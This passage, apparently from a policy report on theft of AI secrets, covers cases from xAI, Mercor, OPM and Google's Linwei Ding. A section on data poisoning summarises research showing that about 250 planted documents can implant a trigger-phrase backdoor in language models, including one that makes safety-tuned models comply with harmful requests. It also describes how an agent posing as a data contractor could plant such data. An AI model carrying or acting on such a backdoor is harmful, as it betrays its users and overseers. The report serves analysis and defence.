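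Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to one count of secretly recording private conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. His trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027 (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*). His lawyers describe him as an overly curious tinkerer. In late November a judge granted him bail of $1 million, citing insufficient evidence that he was spying for the Saudi government (The Jerusalem Post, *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*). Prosecutors filed a motion to reverse that decision, arguing that his ties to Saudi Arabia gave him a reason to flee (KQED, *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*).

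If Alfozan had resigned and taken the Saudi job, he could have brought home everything he had learnt about his craft without being arrested. Governments that can afford to hire experts openly have less need to eavesdrop on them.

FBI director Kash Patel used the arrest to call protecting such technology "one of our highest counterintelligence priorities". The FBI's staffing decisions suggest that this priority competes with other priorities. ITIF cites an October 2025 Washington Post report that the FBI had moved about a quarter of its agents to immigration enforcement, including some from counterintelligence.

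### An alleged theft with no state behind it

Engineers also take secrets to nearby rivals. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers. Its *Complaint* (2025) accused him of misappropriating trade secrets, fraud, breach of contract and unlawful access to data. xAI claimed that he had sold about $7 million of company shares, resigned three days later, and then admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had stolen secrets. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports that he planned to take them to OpenAI. According to PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT-beating technology*, xAI also alleged that he deleted system logs and renamed files to hide the copying.

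xAI sued OpenAI the following month, alleging that it had recruited xAI's staff to get their secrets. Konduparty (2026) writes that the amended complaint centred on Li, who had allegedly disclosed secrets during recruitment talks with OpenAI, and that xAI thought OpenAI wanted its advanced training techniques. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026. xAI had pointed to no misconduct by OpenAI, she wrote, but only to "eight former xAI employees who left for OpenAI at around the same time", as Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026) quotes her.

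She dismissed the amended version on 15 June, this time for good. She reasoned that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging him to steal, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). The distinction matters for methods because an interviewer has to ask what a candidate has done, and a candidate who answers well may reveal something his employer considers secret. Unless the interviewer solicits a secret, or knows that he is hearing one, the company that lost it will struggle to hold the new employer responsible.

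The ruling cleared OpenAI but did not settle whether Li took anything. The FBI had opened its own inquiry. A lawyer quoted in Beck Reed Riden's *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit* said investigators were trying to show that Li meant to benefit OpenAI. That would be ordinary trade secret theft, with no foreign government involved.

Li is a Chinese national, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Elon Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, but xAI said that the secrets were going to OpenAI in San Francisco. An investigator who started from his nationality might have looked for a buyer in Beijing instead.

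### What suspicion costs

Such assumptions can easily go wrong, as they did in the US Justice Department's China Initiative. The department launched it in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and trade secret theft for China's benefit, but prosecutors soon began charging academics with hiding from universities and grant agencies that they had Chinese posts or funding. These charges did not require proof that anyone had stolen anything. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases by late 2021. Only about a quarter included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act, and nearly nine in ten defendants were of Chinese heritage.

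Several of the academic cases failed. A jury could not agree on a verdict for Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee, and a judge acquitted him in September 2021. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their charges against Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, because they no longer thought they could prove them. The department ended the initiative the next month. Matthew Olsen, who ran its national security division, said he had found no sign of racial bias in the prosecutors' decisions, but grouping the cases under that name had created a harmful perception of bias.

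In those years the department also won cases that did involve theft. A judge convicted Hao Zhang of economic espionage in 2020, and a jury convicted Xiaorong You of the same crime in 2021. The main error was to treat undisclosed ties to China as a substitute for evidence that a secret had gone there.

Yu Xie and colleagues measured the effect on scientists in *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), a survey of 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities. Of these, 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 42 per cent were afraid to conduct research, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had previously won federal grants, 45 per cent said they now avoided applying for them.

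People who felt threatened may have been more willing to answer, and many who think about leaving never go. But Xie and colleagues also traced scientists' moves through the affiliations on their papers and found a steady rise in the number returning from the United States to China. Better pay and laboratories in China probably explain part of the rise, since it began before 2018.

A scientist who moves to China because she feels unwelcome takes her experience with her, lawfully and permanently. By the Gillis' argument, that experience is what a thief would find hardest to get. A broad campaign against espionage can therefore give a rival more know-how than it protects. The same objection applies to ITIF's proposal that the United States blacklist Chinese universities whose students have been linked to theft and refuse visas to all their students. This would keep out some future thieves, but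 also many more people who might have spent their careers in American laboratories.

### China's limits on its own researchers

China has the same worry about its own experts. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared these experts might reveal confidential information about China's progress, or that American authorities might detain them and use them as bargaining chips. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and describe afterwards what they had done and whom they had met. The Information soon reported that some DeepSeek employees had been required to hand in their passports.

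These limits make it harder for American companies to recruit Chinese engineers, and for American intelligence officers to meet them. They also keep the engineers away from conferences where they could learn from foreign colleagues. A Chinese researcher working in California who is considering a job in Beijing now has to ask whether she would be allowed to leave China again.

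## Training data and bulk personal data

An engineer who moves abroad can take her experience with her, but not the data on which her old employer trained its models. A foreign state may want data for two purposes, which officials often conflate. Developers use training data to improve a model. Examples include expert-written answers, simulated workplaces where the model can practise, driving logs, and military images with the vehicles labelled. Bulk personal data consists of records on large numbers of people, such as their health, finances, movements or security clearances. A state collects it mainly to learn about those people, and can use a finished model to search it for patterns.

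If someone replaces every patient's name in a set of medical questions and answers, a model can learn just as much from it, but replacing the names in a list of officials with large debts makes the list useless to a spy. A thief can also delete training data once his model has learned from it, but he has to keep personal records for as long as he wants to look people up.

### The theft of US personnel records

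In 2018 Baker suggested that AI's need for data might explain why China and other adversaries stole so much of it. His example was the breach at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources agency. He was a victim of that breach and declined to say who was responsible.

In 2015, the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) disclosed that intruders had stolen the personnel files of 4.2 million current and former federal employees and, in a separate theft, background-investigation records on 21.5 million people. Of the 21.5 million, 19.7 million had applied for an investigation and most of the rest were their spouses or partners. The intruders also took the fingerprints of 5.6 million people. Applicants for a security clearance have to list their past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and some mental health treatment. Some of the files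 also included findings from investigators' interviews.

A foreign service can use such records to narrow millions of people down to those worth approaching. Suppose 10 per cent of the 19.7 million applicants have serious debts, 1 per cent have close relatives in the service's own country, and 25 per cent can see highly classified material. If these traits are independent, about 4,900 people have all three. An ordinary database can list them in seconds, with their home addresses and the names of their relatives.

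A name missing from the files can be just as revealing, because the CIA handles its own clearances. A supposed State Department employee who does not appear in OPM's records may therefore be a spy. The Washington Post reported in September 2015 that the CIA had pulled officers out of the US embassy in Beijing as a precaution.

The same records would add little to the training of a general-purpose model. If each applicant's file contains 2,000 words of original text, the whole collection is about 50 billion tokens, or a third of 1 per cent of the 15 trillion that DeepSeek says it used to train V3. Most of that text is names, addresses and dates in the same order, and a model could learn the pattern from a few thousand forms. A model is also a poor way to store facts about individuals, because it may reproduce them incorrectly, whereas a database returns the exact entry.

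The dates don't fit a training motive either. The intruders copied the background files in 2014, three years before the first transformer. Intelligence services wanted lists of their rivals' officials long before that. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect in June 2015 and said the United States would not have hesitated to do the same given the chance.

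Baker was right that the records would also help whoever stole them to understand how American officials think and to find their weaknesses. An AI system would make that easier, but it would be a tool for exploiting the theft, and a spy agency would have wanted the files without it.

Some personal data is good training material. Developers use large collections of X-rays to train models that interpret X-rays, and genetic data can help a model learn how genes relate to disease. A state building medical AI might steal hospital records to train it, and wouldn't need to know who the patients were.

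### Anthem, Equifax and the indictments

Two other large thefts of American personal data led to indictments that say more about who was responsible.

| Breach | People affected | Main contents | Whom US prosecutors charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPM (disclosed 2015) | 21.5 million in the background files | Clearance forms, interview findings, fingerprints | No one for the theft itself |
| Anthem, a health insurer (disclosed 2015) | 78.8 million | Names, birth dates, Social Security numbers, employment and income data | Two members of a hacking group based in China (2019) |
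| Equifax, a credit-reporting company (disclosed 2017) | About 145 million | Names, birth dates, Social Security numbers | Four members of the Chinese military (2020) |

The Equifax indictment alleges that the hackers worked for the Chinese state, which the Anthem indictment does not. It also charges them with economic espionage, because prosecutors treated the company's compiled data and database designs as trade secrets. The closest thing to a prosecution in the OPM case was the 2017 arrest of Yu Pingan, a Chinese national who supplied a rare piece of malware that researchers had linked to the breach, but prosecutors charged him over attacks on private companies.

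When Attorney General William Barr announced the Equifax charges, he attributed all three thefts to China. He said such data could help China develop AI tools and choose intelligence targets. The stolen data is much better suited to choosing targets. Anthem found no sign that the hackers had taken diagnoses or test results, the part of an insurer's files that could train a medical model. They did take Social Security numbers, which all three collections contain, so a thief with all three can match a person's clearance form to his insurance and credit records.

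Personal records also keep their value much longer than model weights or training methods. Fingerprints do not change, and an official's brother is still his brother ten years later. Better AI can make old stolen records more useful. In 2014 a spy agency would have needed a large staff to read the free-text notes in millions of files. At RAND's figure of less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a model could now read 50 billion tokens of such notes for less than $250,000. The agency could use an open-weight model, so it wouldn't need to steal one.

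### What makes some training data scarce

AI companies collected most of the public web years ago, and anyone else can do the same. According to Kannegieter, in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*, today's models still struggle in fields that are poorly documented online, so developers pay specialists to produce new material. Mercor, a San Francisco company founded in 2023, recruits doctors, lawyers and scientists to write problems hard enough to make a model fail, and then to correct its answers.

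Mercor pays experts an average of $111 an hour to train AI, and doctors up to $250, according to company figures reported in Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, says developers want three to four times as much expert work as Mercor can supply. He has an obvious interest in claiming a shortage, but the pay suggests that good experts are hard to find.

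This training material can become obsolete quickly. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who trains models for Mercor's competitor Surge AI, told reporters that he writes problems he is sure no model will solve for two years, enters them into the latest ChatGPT, and gets the answer in half an hour. A stolen set of last year's hardest questions may therefore be useless for training a current model.

Developers also buy practice environments for reinforcement learning. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a company that wants its model to make better slides. A data vendor builds a copy of PowerPoint for the model to practise in, and hires consultants and designers to write the rules for scoring its work. For programming, a vendor can buy a company's old code with its bugs still in it and check whether the model finds the same fixes as the company's engineers.

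A useful set of training tasks can be small. Mercor says its specialists prepared 1,928 tasks to train a version of Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model. According to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, the model's success rate on 480 separate test tasks then rose from 16 to 27 per cent. This result comes from the seller's own test, but if it is roughly right, a collection that fits on a memory stick can noticeably improve a model, and limits on the volume of outgoing data would do little to protect it.

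Records of people doing real work are scarce because companies have usually kept them private. Foody told *Wired* that experts who simulate tasks do not reproduce the disorder of a real company. In China, a record of a user's actions in an application can sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete record of a work task for about 10,000 yuan, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). At those prices, 10,000 of the cheaper records would cost 10 to 30 million yuan.

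American brokers have offered companies $350,000 to $1.8 million for copies of their emails, documents and internal messages, according to Infobae's *Empresas de IA ofrecen hasta USD 2 millones por los correos* (2026), which draws on Wired's reporting. These are opening offers from strangers, not confirmed sales. The bids for Spirit Airlines' digital records are better evidence of what buyers will pay. After going bankrupt, the airline put up for sale records that include 80,000 email accounts, 500 million internal messages and 20.6 million files. Google bid $10 million, and Micro1, a data company, bid $12.5 million.

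The Spirit records are both training data and bulk personal data. A developer would use them to teach a model how an airline's staff solve problems, but the messages also mention medical appointments and family troubles. The flight attendants' union objected in court and wants the identifying details removed. The sale is on hold. A lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, which supports the union, doubts that removing names would be enough, because so much of the personal information is in ordinary conversation. A foreign service that stole the archive could use it to train a model or to gather information about individual employees.

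Sensor data is scarce when only real operations can produce it. A carmaker must drive a great many miles to record enough rare accidents, and an army learns what camouflaged vehicles look like from a drone mainly by flying drones over a war. Reuters reported in December 2024 that OCHI, a Ukrainian system that gathers video from drone crews, had collected 2 million hours of battlefield footage since 2022. A country at peace cannot hire experts to create such footage, so it must get it from an ally, stage exercises that only partly resemble combat, or steal it.

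### Buying instead of stealing

Chinese developers can buy much of the expert-made training data. Forbes reported that the six largest Chinese AI developers spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. The basis for this estimate is weak because, according to EconoTimes, Forbes got it from two entrepreneurs who said they had heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It also covers all data labelling, not just expert work.

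ChinaTalk named nine American vendors with links to Chinese developers but did not establish that all of them had sold practice environments. One of the nine, AfterQuery, reportedly gets half of its $100 million in annual revenue from Chinese customers. Mercor depends much less on Chinese customers. Куликова reports in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* that Forbes put China's share of Mercor's second-quarter revenue at 2 per cent, and that in December 2026 Foody put it at under 1 per cent and denied helping anyone copy American models. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor nevertheless plans to open an Asian office next year, partly to win more Chinese clients.

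Consumer Action for a Strong Economy, a free-market advocacy group, argues that "what once had to be stolen can increasingly be purchased", according to Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026). That is fair for standard products, which cost a vendor almost nothing to sell again. Buyers can also avoid much trial and error. Chinese developers reportedly buy the same environments as Anthropic and OpenAI because they assume those companies already know which ones work. A thief would get the same files but not the vendor's help in using them.

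Theft remains attractive when an owner refuses to sell its data. ChinaTalk reports that American developers may pay four or five times the usual price for exclusive rights to an environment, partly to keep their training recipes confidential. Even then, a vendor can avoid repeating its mistakes from an exclusive project when it builds something similar for a competitor.

### The breach at Mercor

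Vendors hold material from several leading developers, which makes them attractive to hackers. On 30 March 2026 the extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen 4 terabytes of data from Mercor. The company confirmed a breach and said it was one of thousands of victims of an attack on LiteLLM, a program that connects applications to AI services (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). A hacking group called TeamPCP had planted code in LiteLLM to collect login details. The code was found and removed within hours, but developers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day.

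Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include internal messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. It also claimed to have source code and database records. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* notes that Mercor did not confirm how much the hackers had taken. By late April the company faced at least seven class-action lawsuits. They allege that the breach exposed contractors' job interviews, facial data and screenshots of their computers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026). Mercor strongly disputes the claims.

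Mercor's customers worried more that the files might reveal how they train their models. The Next Web (2026) lists data selection criteria, labelling instructions and training strategies among the secrets the breach may have exposed. Meta suspended work with Mercor indefinitely while it investigated. OpenAI continued its projects but looked into whether its training data had leaked.

The reported asking price was $1 million for non-exclusive use of the files. Kannegieter compares this with the more than $1.5 million a day that Mercor was then paying its contractors. Whether the price was a bargain depends on how much finished training data the files contained, and he notes that no outsider knows.

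No published account names a state. GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* judges that the evidence points to TeamPCP, despite a claim of responsibility in the name of Lapsus$, and security researchers think the two groups had begun to work together. But a state could have bought a copy of the data through an intermediary without taking part in the break-in, and a gang that sells to several buyers has no reason to name them.

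If the lawsuits are right about the contractors' files, the files could be as valuable to a spy as the training data. They would identify experts who know what leading developers want their models to learn, and would include recordings of the experts' faces and voices. A foreign intelligence service could use the files to choose whom to approach with an offer of consulting work.

### The US rule on selling personal data

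A state can also buy personal data. Data brokers legally collect and resell records of where people go, what they owe and what illnesses they have. A US regulation, 28 CFR Part 202, restricts such sales to the country's adversaries. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Issues Final Rule to Address Urgent National Security Risks* names six "countries of concern": China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. The rule also covers companies that are based in those countries or at least half owned by them, as well as many of the companies' employees and the countries' residents.

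The rule generally applies once the data in a deal, added up over the previous 12 months, exceeds a threshold:

| Type of data | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people |
| Three related kinds of biological data, such as measurements of a person's proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as facial images and voice prints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
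| Health records | 10,000 people |
| Financial records | 10,000 people |
| Personal identifiers, such as Social Security numbers | 100,000 people |

A collection that combines several types of data has to meet only the lowest of their thresholds. No minimum applies to data that a seller markets as linked to current or recent government employees, or to location data from sensitive government sites on a published list.

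Above these thresholds, Americans may not sell data to the six countries through brokerage deals or give them access to bulk genomic and related biological data. They may still hire staff, use suppliers and accept certain investments from those countries if they follow security requirements that prevent these parties from accessing the data. An American broker who sells to a buyer in any other foreign country must make the buyer promise not to pass the data on to any of the six.

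The rule counts anonymised and even encrypted records, so removing names does not exempt a seller. This is sensible because a buyer can often identify people by combining the data with other records. For example, location data that shows a phone at one house every night and at an intelligence agency every day can identify its owner without a name.

The rule took effect on 8 April 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025). The law firm McDermott's *Navigating DOJ’s Final Rule on Preventing Access to Bulk US Sensitive Data* (2025) notes that an enforcement grace period ended on 8 July. Further compliance duties began that October. PolicyRisk's *DOJ Data Security Program* still described the rule as in force in May 2026.

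Most training data falls outside the rule. It excludes information that does not relate to an individual, including trade secrets, so an American vendor can still sell a simulated office or a set of hard legal problems to a Chinese developer. The advocacy group that complained about these sales wants new restrictions on them. The rule also does nothing to stop hackers. It may even give a state more reason to steal personal data by closing a lawful way to get it, although theft is riskier and usually slower than buying.

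### Planting false data

A foreign state can also harm a rival's AI by adding false data to its training set, the kind of sabotage Baker expected. Researchers call this data poisoning. The attacker may try to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger phrase, so testers who do not know the phrase will miss it.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1 per cent. For a set of 15 trillion tokens, that would mean planting 15 billion tokens, or about 9 million documents of 1,680 tokens each. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attacker needs more documents when the training set is larger. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two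 universities.

The researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They trained some models of each size on about 20 tokens per weight, so the largest of these had more than 20 times as much clean training text as the smallest. They trained other models of the two smallest sizes on half or twice as many tokens per weight. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data, each consisting of a piece of ordinary text, the trigger phrase and a string of random tokens. They wanted the models to write gibberish after the phrase and behave normally otherwise.

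The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model tested, even though those 250 made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training tokens. The amount of clean data made little difference. Further tests on an existing model, with a trigger that made it switch from English to German, showed the same pattern.

Souly and colleagues also poisoned the later stage of training, in which developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests. In tests on a Llama model with 8 billion weights and on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, they planted examples that taught the models to comply with such requests whenever the trigger appeared. Again, the number of planted examples mattered far more than their share of the data. For the Llama model, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely affected the attack.

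These results do not show that 250 documents could sabotage a leading commercial model. A model with a trillion weights is about 77 times as large as the largest one in the study. Gibberish is also easy to teach and easy to notice, while a saboteur would prefer subtler behaviour, such as writing insecure code for one particular ministry. The researchers don't know whether more complex behaviour needs more examples, and they didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that commercial developers use. In the language-switching tests, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

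Still, an attacker needs far less access than the older assumption implied. Anyone can publish 250 web pages, though a developer may not collect them or may filter them out. Data suppliers offer a more direct route. Souly and colleagues note that developers often get later-stage training data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate. A foreign agent could sign up as an expert and write training examples designed to corrupt the model.

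Data thieves run the same risk. A developer that suspects an intruder could plant a poisoned dataset for the thief to steal, and the thief would have trouble spotting a few hundred bad documents among millions. If the thief trains a model on the dataset, the model may acquire a backdoor whose trigger only the developer knows.

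## The design of AI supercomputers and the Google case

A developer with good data, methods and AI chips still has to combine the chips into a machine that can train a model. The chips have to exchange results constantly, and the machine has to keep running when some of them break. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied documents about how Google's machines do this. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage, which the FBI called the first such conviction related to AI. The judge overturned that part of the verdict less than seven months later.

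### How thousands of chips become one machine

The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes Google's system. Google's AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which it buys from another company, and tensor processing units (TPUs), which it designs itself. A TPU has one part that does most of the arithmetic, another for calculations in which most of the numbers are zero, a connection to fast memory, and a link to other TPUs. Google puts several chips in a machine and several machines in a rack, then connects the racks so that thousands of chips can work on one model.

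Chips that train the same model depend on each other's results. In a common arrangement, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and trains on different examples, and all the groups have to combine their results before any can take the next step. If a model with one trillion weights is spread over a group of 250 chips, each chip handles 4 billion weights, and at two bytes per weight its results take up 8 gigabytes. With a standard method of adding up the results, each chip sends about twice that, 16 gigabytes, at every step.

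If the arithmetic takes 2 seconds and each chip can send 50 gigabytes a second, the exchange takes about 0.3 seconds, so the chips spend 86 per cent of their time calculating. On a network a quarter as fast, the share falls to 61 per cent. Engineers can avoid some of the delay by sending early results while the chips compute later ones, but this takes careful programming.

The network cards affect the delay too. In an ordinary server, the central processor does much of the work of sending and receiving data. A SmartNIC is a network card that does this work instead. Google designed its own SmartNIC, with a component built to move large amounts of data with little delay.

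Several layers of software run on this hardware. Some manage the work inside a chip, and others handle communication between chips. The cluster management system decides which jobs run on which machines and in what order. Prosecutors called it the "brain" of Google's supercomputing data centres.

Software also has to deal with breakdowns. If each chip fails once in five years on average, a cluster of 10,000 has five or six failures a day, and any one of them can stop a training run. Engineers therefore save a copy of the weights at regular intervals and restart from the latest copy after a failure. With hourly copies, each failure loses half an hour of work on average, or about 2.7 hours a day in total. More frequent copies reduce that loss, but saving them takes time. If each copy takes a minute, the best interval is about 23 minutes, and copying and lost work together take up about two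 hours a day.

A person or program must then find the broken chip, switch to a spare and restart the run. If that takes 30 minutes each time, the run loses another 2.7 hours a day. Software that can do it in three minutes cuts that loss to 16 minutes.

### What the knowledge is worth to a buyer of ordinary chips

A chip's advertised speed is a maximum that real training runs never reach. If better software raises the speed of a company's 10,000 chips from 25 to 40 per cent of their maximum, they can do as much work as 16,000 chips could before. If export controls prevent a state from buying another 6,000 chips, it has a strong reason to want that software. If it has to use weaker domestic chips, it needs more of them for the same training run, so it has more connections to manage and more failures to recover from.

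Much of what Ding took concerned equipment that only Google has. Prosecutors divided the material into seven categories, most of which were specifications and design documents rather than working software.

| Categories | Subject | What a thief would still need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | TPU chips, machines and systems, and the software that manages them | A factory able to make a similar chip |
| 4 and 5 | Google's custom GPU machines, and the software that connects GPUs and assigns their work | GPUs, and engineers to write similar software |
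| 6 and 7 | The SmartNIC's special chip component and its networking software | A factory to make the component, or a comparable card from another supplier |

The GPU documents were probably the most useful to a Chinese start-up, which could buy or rent GPUs but had no TPUs. The TPU documents were valuable to companies that designed their own chips, including American companies. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), some of the chip blueprints were meant to give Google an advantage over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on Nvidia.

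### How Ding copied the documents

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on software that helped GPUs run efficiently, so he was allowed to read much of this material. According to The Wire China, which reconstructed the case from the trial evidence, he was in touch from August 2020 with a recruiter in China, who introduced him to six companies without success. The delivery company Meituan thought he had too little experience with GPUs. Another firm's technical department worried that Google's infrastructure was so specialised that its engineers might not adapt well elsewhere.

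In spring 2022 the recruiter introduced Ding to Yuan Ye, chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a start-up that wanted a chief technology officer. Ding spoke to Yuan in May and began uploading documents on the 21st. He copied text and screenshots from Google's internal network into the Notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and sent them to his personal Google account. This removed the author names and folder locations that Google's monitoring software checked. He uploaded 129 files on the first day and nearly 600 within about three months, and continued until May 2023.

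Rongshu offered Ding the job in June 2022, at 100,000 yuan (about $14,800) a month. In August, Yuan asked him to tell the company's software group about Google's internal library, but Ding preferred to wait until he was back in China. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding answered that the documents were confidential but that knowledge no longer was once a person had left the job. The law makes a similar distinction between secrets and skill, but Ding had already copied hundreds of the documents.

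### His ventures in China

Ding spent the winter of 2022–23 in China, where he joined meetings with investors as Rongshu's chief technology officer. OpenAI released ChatGPT soon after he arrived, and by February he and Yuan were planning to buy Nvidia chips and build a supercomputer that could train a large language model. Three venture capital firms met them in April, but none invested. One, Sinovation Ventures, wanted a more detailed explanation of how the system would work. Ding left Rongshu later that month.

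On 30 May 2023 he applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, on behalf of his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Prosecutors alleged that his demonstration video showed Google's technology, and that he invented a reference from a Google vice-president he had never met. They said he set up an email account in the man's name and, the day before a planned phone call, downloaded a program that disguises voices. Nobody established whether the call took place.

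MiraclePlus accepted him, and in November he signed an agreement giving one of its affiliates 7 per cent of Zhisuan in return for investment. Four days later he presented the company to investors in Beijing. In his slides he claimed to be one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a computing platform with tens of thousands of AI chips. A company document said of Google's platform that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it" and then adapt it to China's conditions.

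Several of the customers he hoped to win, including the supercomputer maker Sugon and a government think tank, belonged to the state. He told MiraclePlus's founder that Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, would invest 10 million yuan under certain conditions. Around early December he also applied to a talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the "international level".

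### How Google found out

Google first noticed Ding's uploads on 2 December 2023, when he uploaded more files while in China. An investigator called him six days later, and Ding said he had no plans to leave Google. He signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential material, and the investigator closed the case. That week, an intern was scanning Ding's badge at the California office because Ding had asked him to make it appear that he was there. Google had an alert for employees whose badge and computer were in different places, but it did not flag Ding.

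In late December, three weeks after the investigator's call, someone outside the company told Google about the Beijing presentation. Google locked his laptop, went through the old logs and found the earlier uploads. FBI agents searched his house on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who studies Chinese economic espionage, called Google's work on insider threats "horrific". But the uploads were hard to find without a tip. Google's systems recorded about six million uploads and downloads a day. If each of Ding's roughly 1,200 documents counted as one upload, they made up about one in every 1.7 million transfers over the eleven months. A monitoring program that relied on labels in the documents was unlikely to detect them once he had removed the labels.

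### How much he took

Published accounts give very different figures for the theft because they count different things.

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 500 files | Confidential files in the prosecutors' first account, from 2024 |
| More than 1,000 files | Separate confidential files in the 2025 indictment |
| More than 1,200 documents, with over 14,000 pages | The uploads described at trial |
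| 105 documents, with 2,425 pages | The documents that prosecutors said contained trade secrets |

Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology* explains that the initial figure was 500 files, which the later indictment raised to 1,000. The "more than two thousand pages" in official statements are the 2,425 pages of alleged secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* and The Wire China both give 105 documents. Infobae confused documents with pages and reported that only 105 of the 14,000 pages contained secrets, which understates the alleged theft of secrets by a factor of 23. The other 11,600 or so pages may well have been confidential, but prosecutors did not charge them as trade secrets.

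### The arguments at trial

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade secret theft. In February 2025 they replaced these with seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of documents. At the trial in January 2026, they argued that his crime was to take technology that belonged to Google, build a company on it and offer to help a foreign government build the same thing. They told the jury that he was free to leave Google, start a business in China and want China to succeed.

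Ding's lawyers presented him as an engineer who took notes to remember his work and, like many people in Silicon Valley, planned a start-up before leaving his job. They pointed out that large numbers of Google employees and contractors could see many of the documents. A defence expert, Steve Novak, found it "very implausible" that anyone could rebuild all or part of Google's system from the 105 documents. Prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the files to anyone or opened them after uploading them, and the defence said there was no proof of commercial use.

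The argument that many people could see the material was legally weak, because an owner may share a secret with employees who need it. According to the indictment, Google also limited the most sensitive material to people whose work related to it, which at such a big company could still be many people.

The lack of any proven use matters more for judging the damage than for judging guilt, because theft is a crime even if nobody benefits. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding downloaded the files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so he had them at hand as he prepared to move. Novak's doubts are reasonable, but documents that cannot reproduce a whole system may still save a competitor months of work.

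The jury deliberated for less than three hours and convicted him on all 14 counts.

### Why the espionage convictions failed

Judge Vince Chhabria had doubted the espionage charges from the start. In 2025 Ding asked him to dismiss them because no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. The judge refused, since the law does not require this, Courthouse News reported. But he also wrote that it seemed "dubious" that Ding wanted to benefit China "as opposed to benefiting himself", according to Law360's *USA v. Ding* (2024).

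After the trial, on 29 June 2026, the judge refused to acquit Ding on the theft counts or grant him a new trial, finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. *Ex-Google engineer acquitted of economic espionage after US jury conviction* (Miller, 2026) quotes him as calling it a "rare criminal trial" in which the government had won a conviction without enough evidence on one element of the crime.

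The prosecution's main problem was timing. The charges covered June 2022 to April 2023. According to Mint, the judge wrote that the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended "during the May 2022–April 2023 timeframe" that he would benefit the Chinese government. The prosecution had argued that he wanted to help two state-controlled entities, one with an AI supercomputer and the other with custom chips. But his documented approaches to state bodies, such as his talent-programme application, came in late 2023, months after the charged period.

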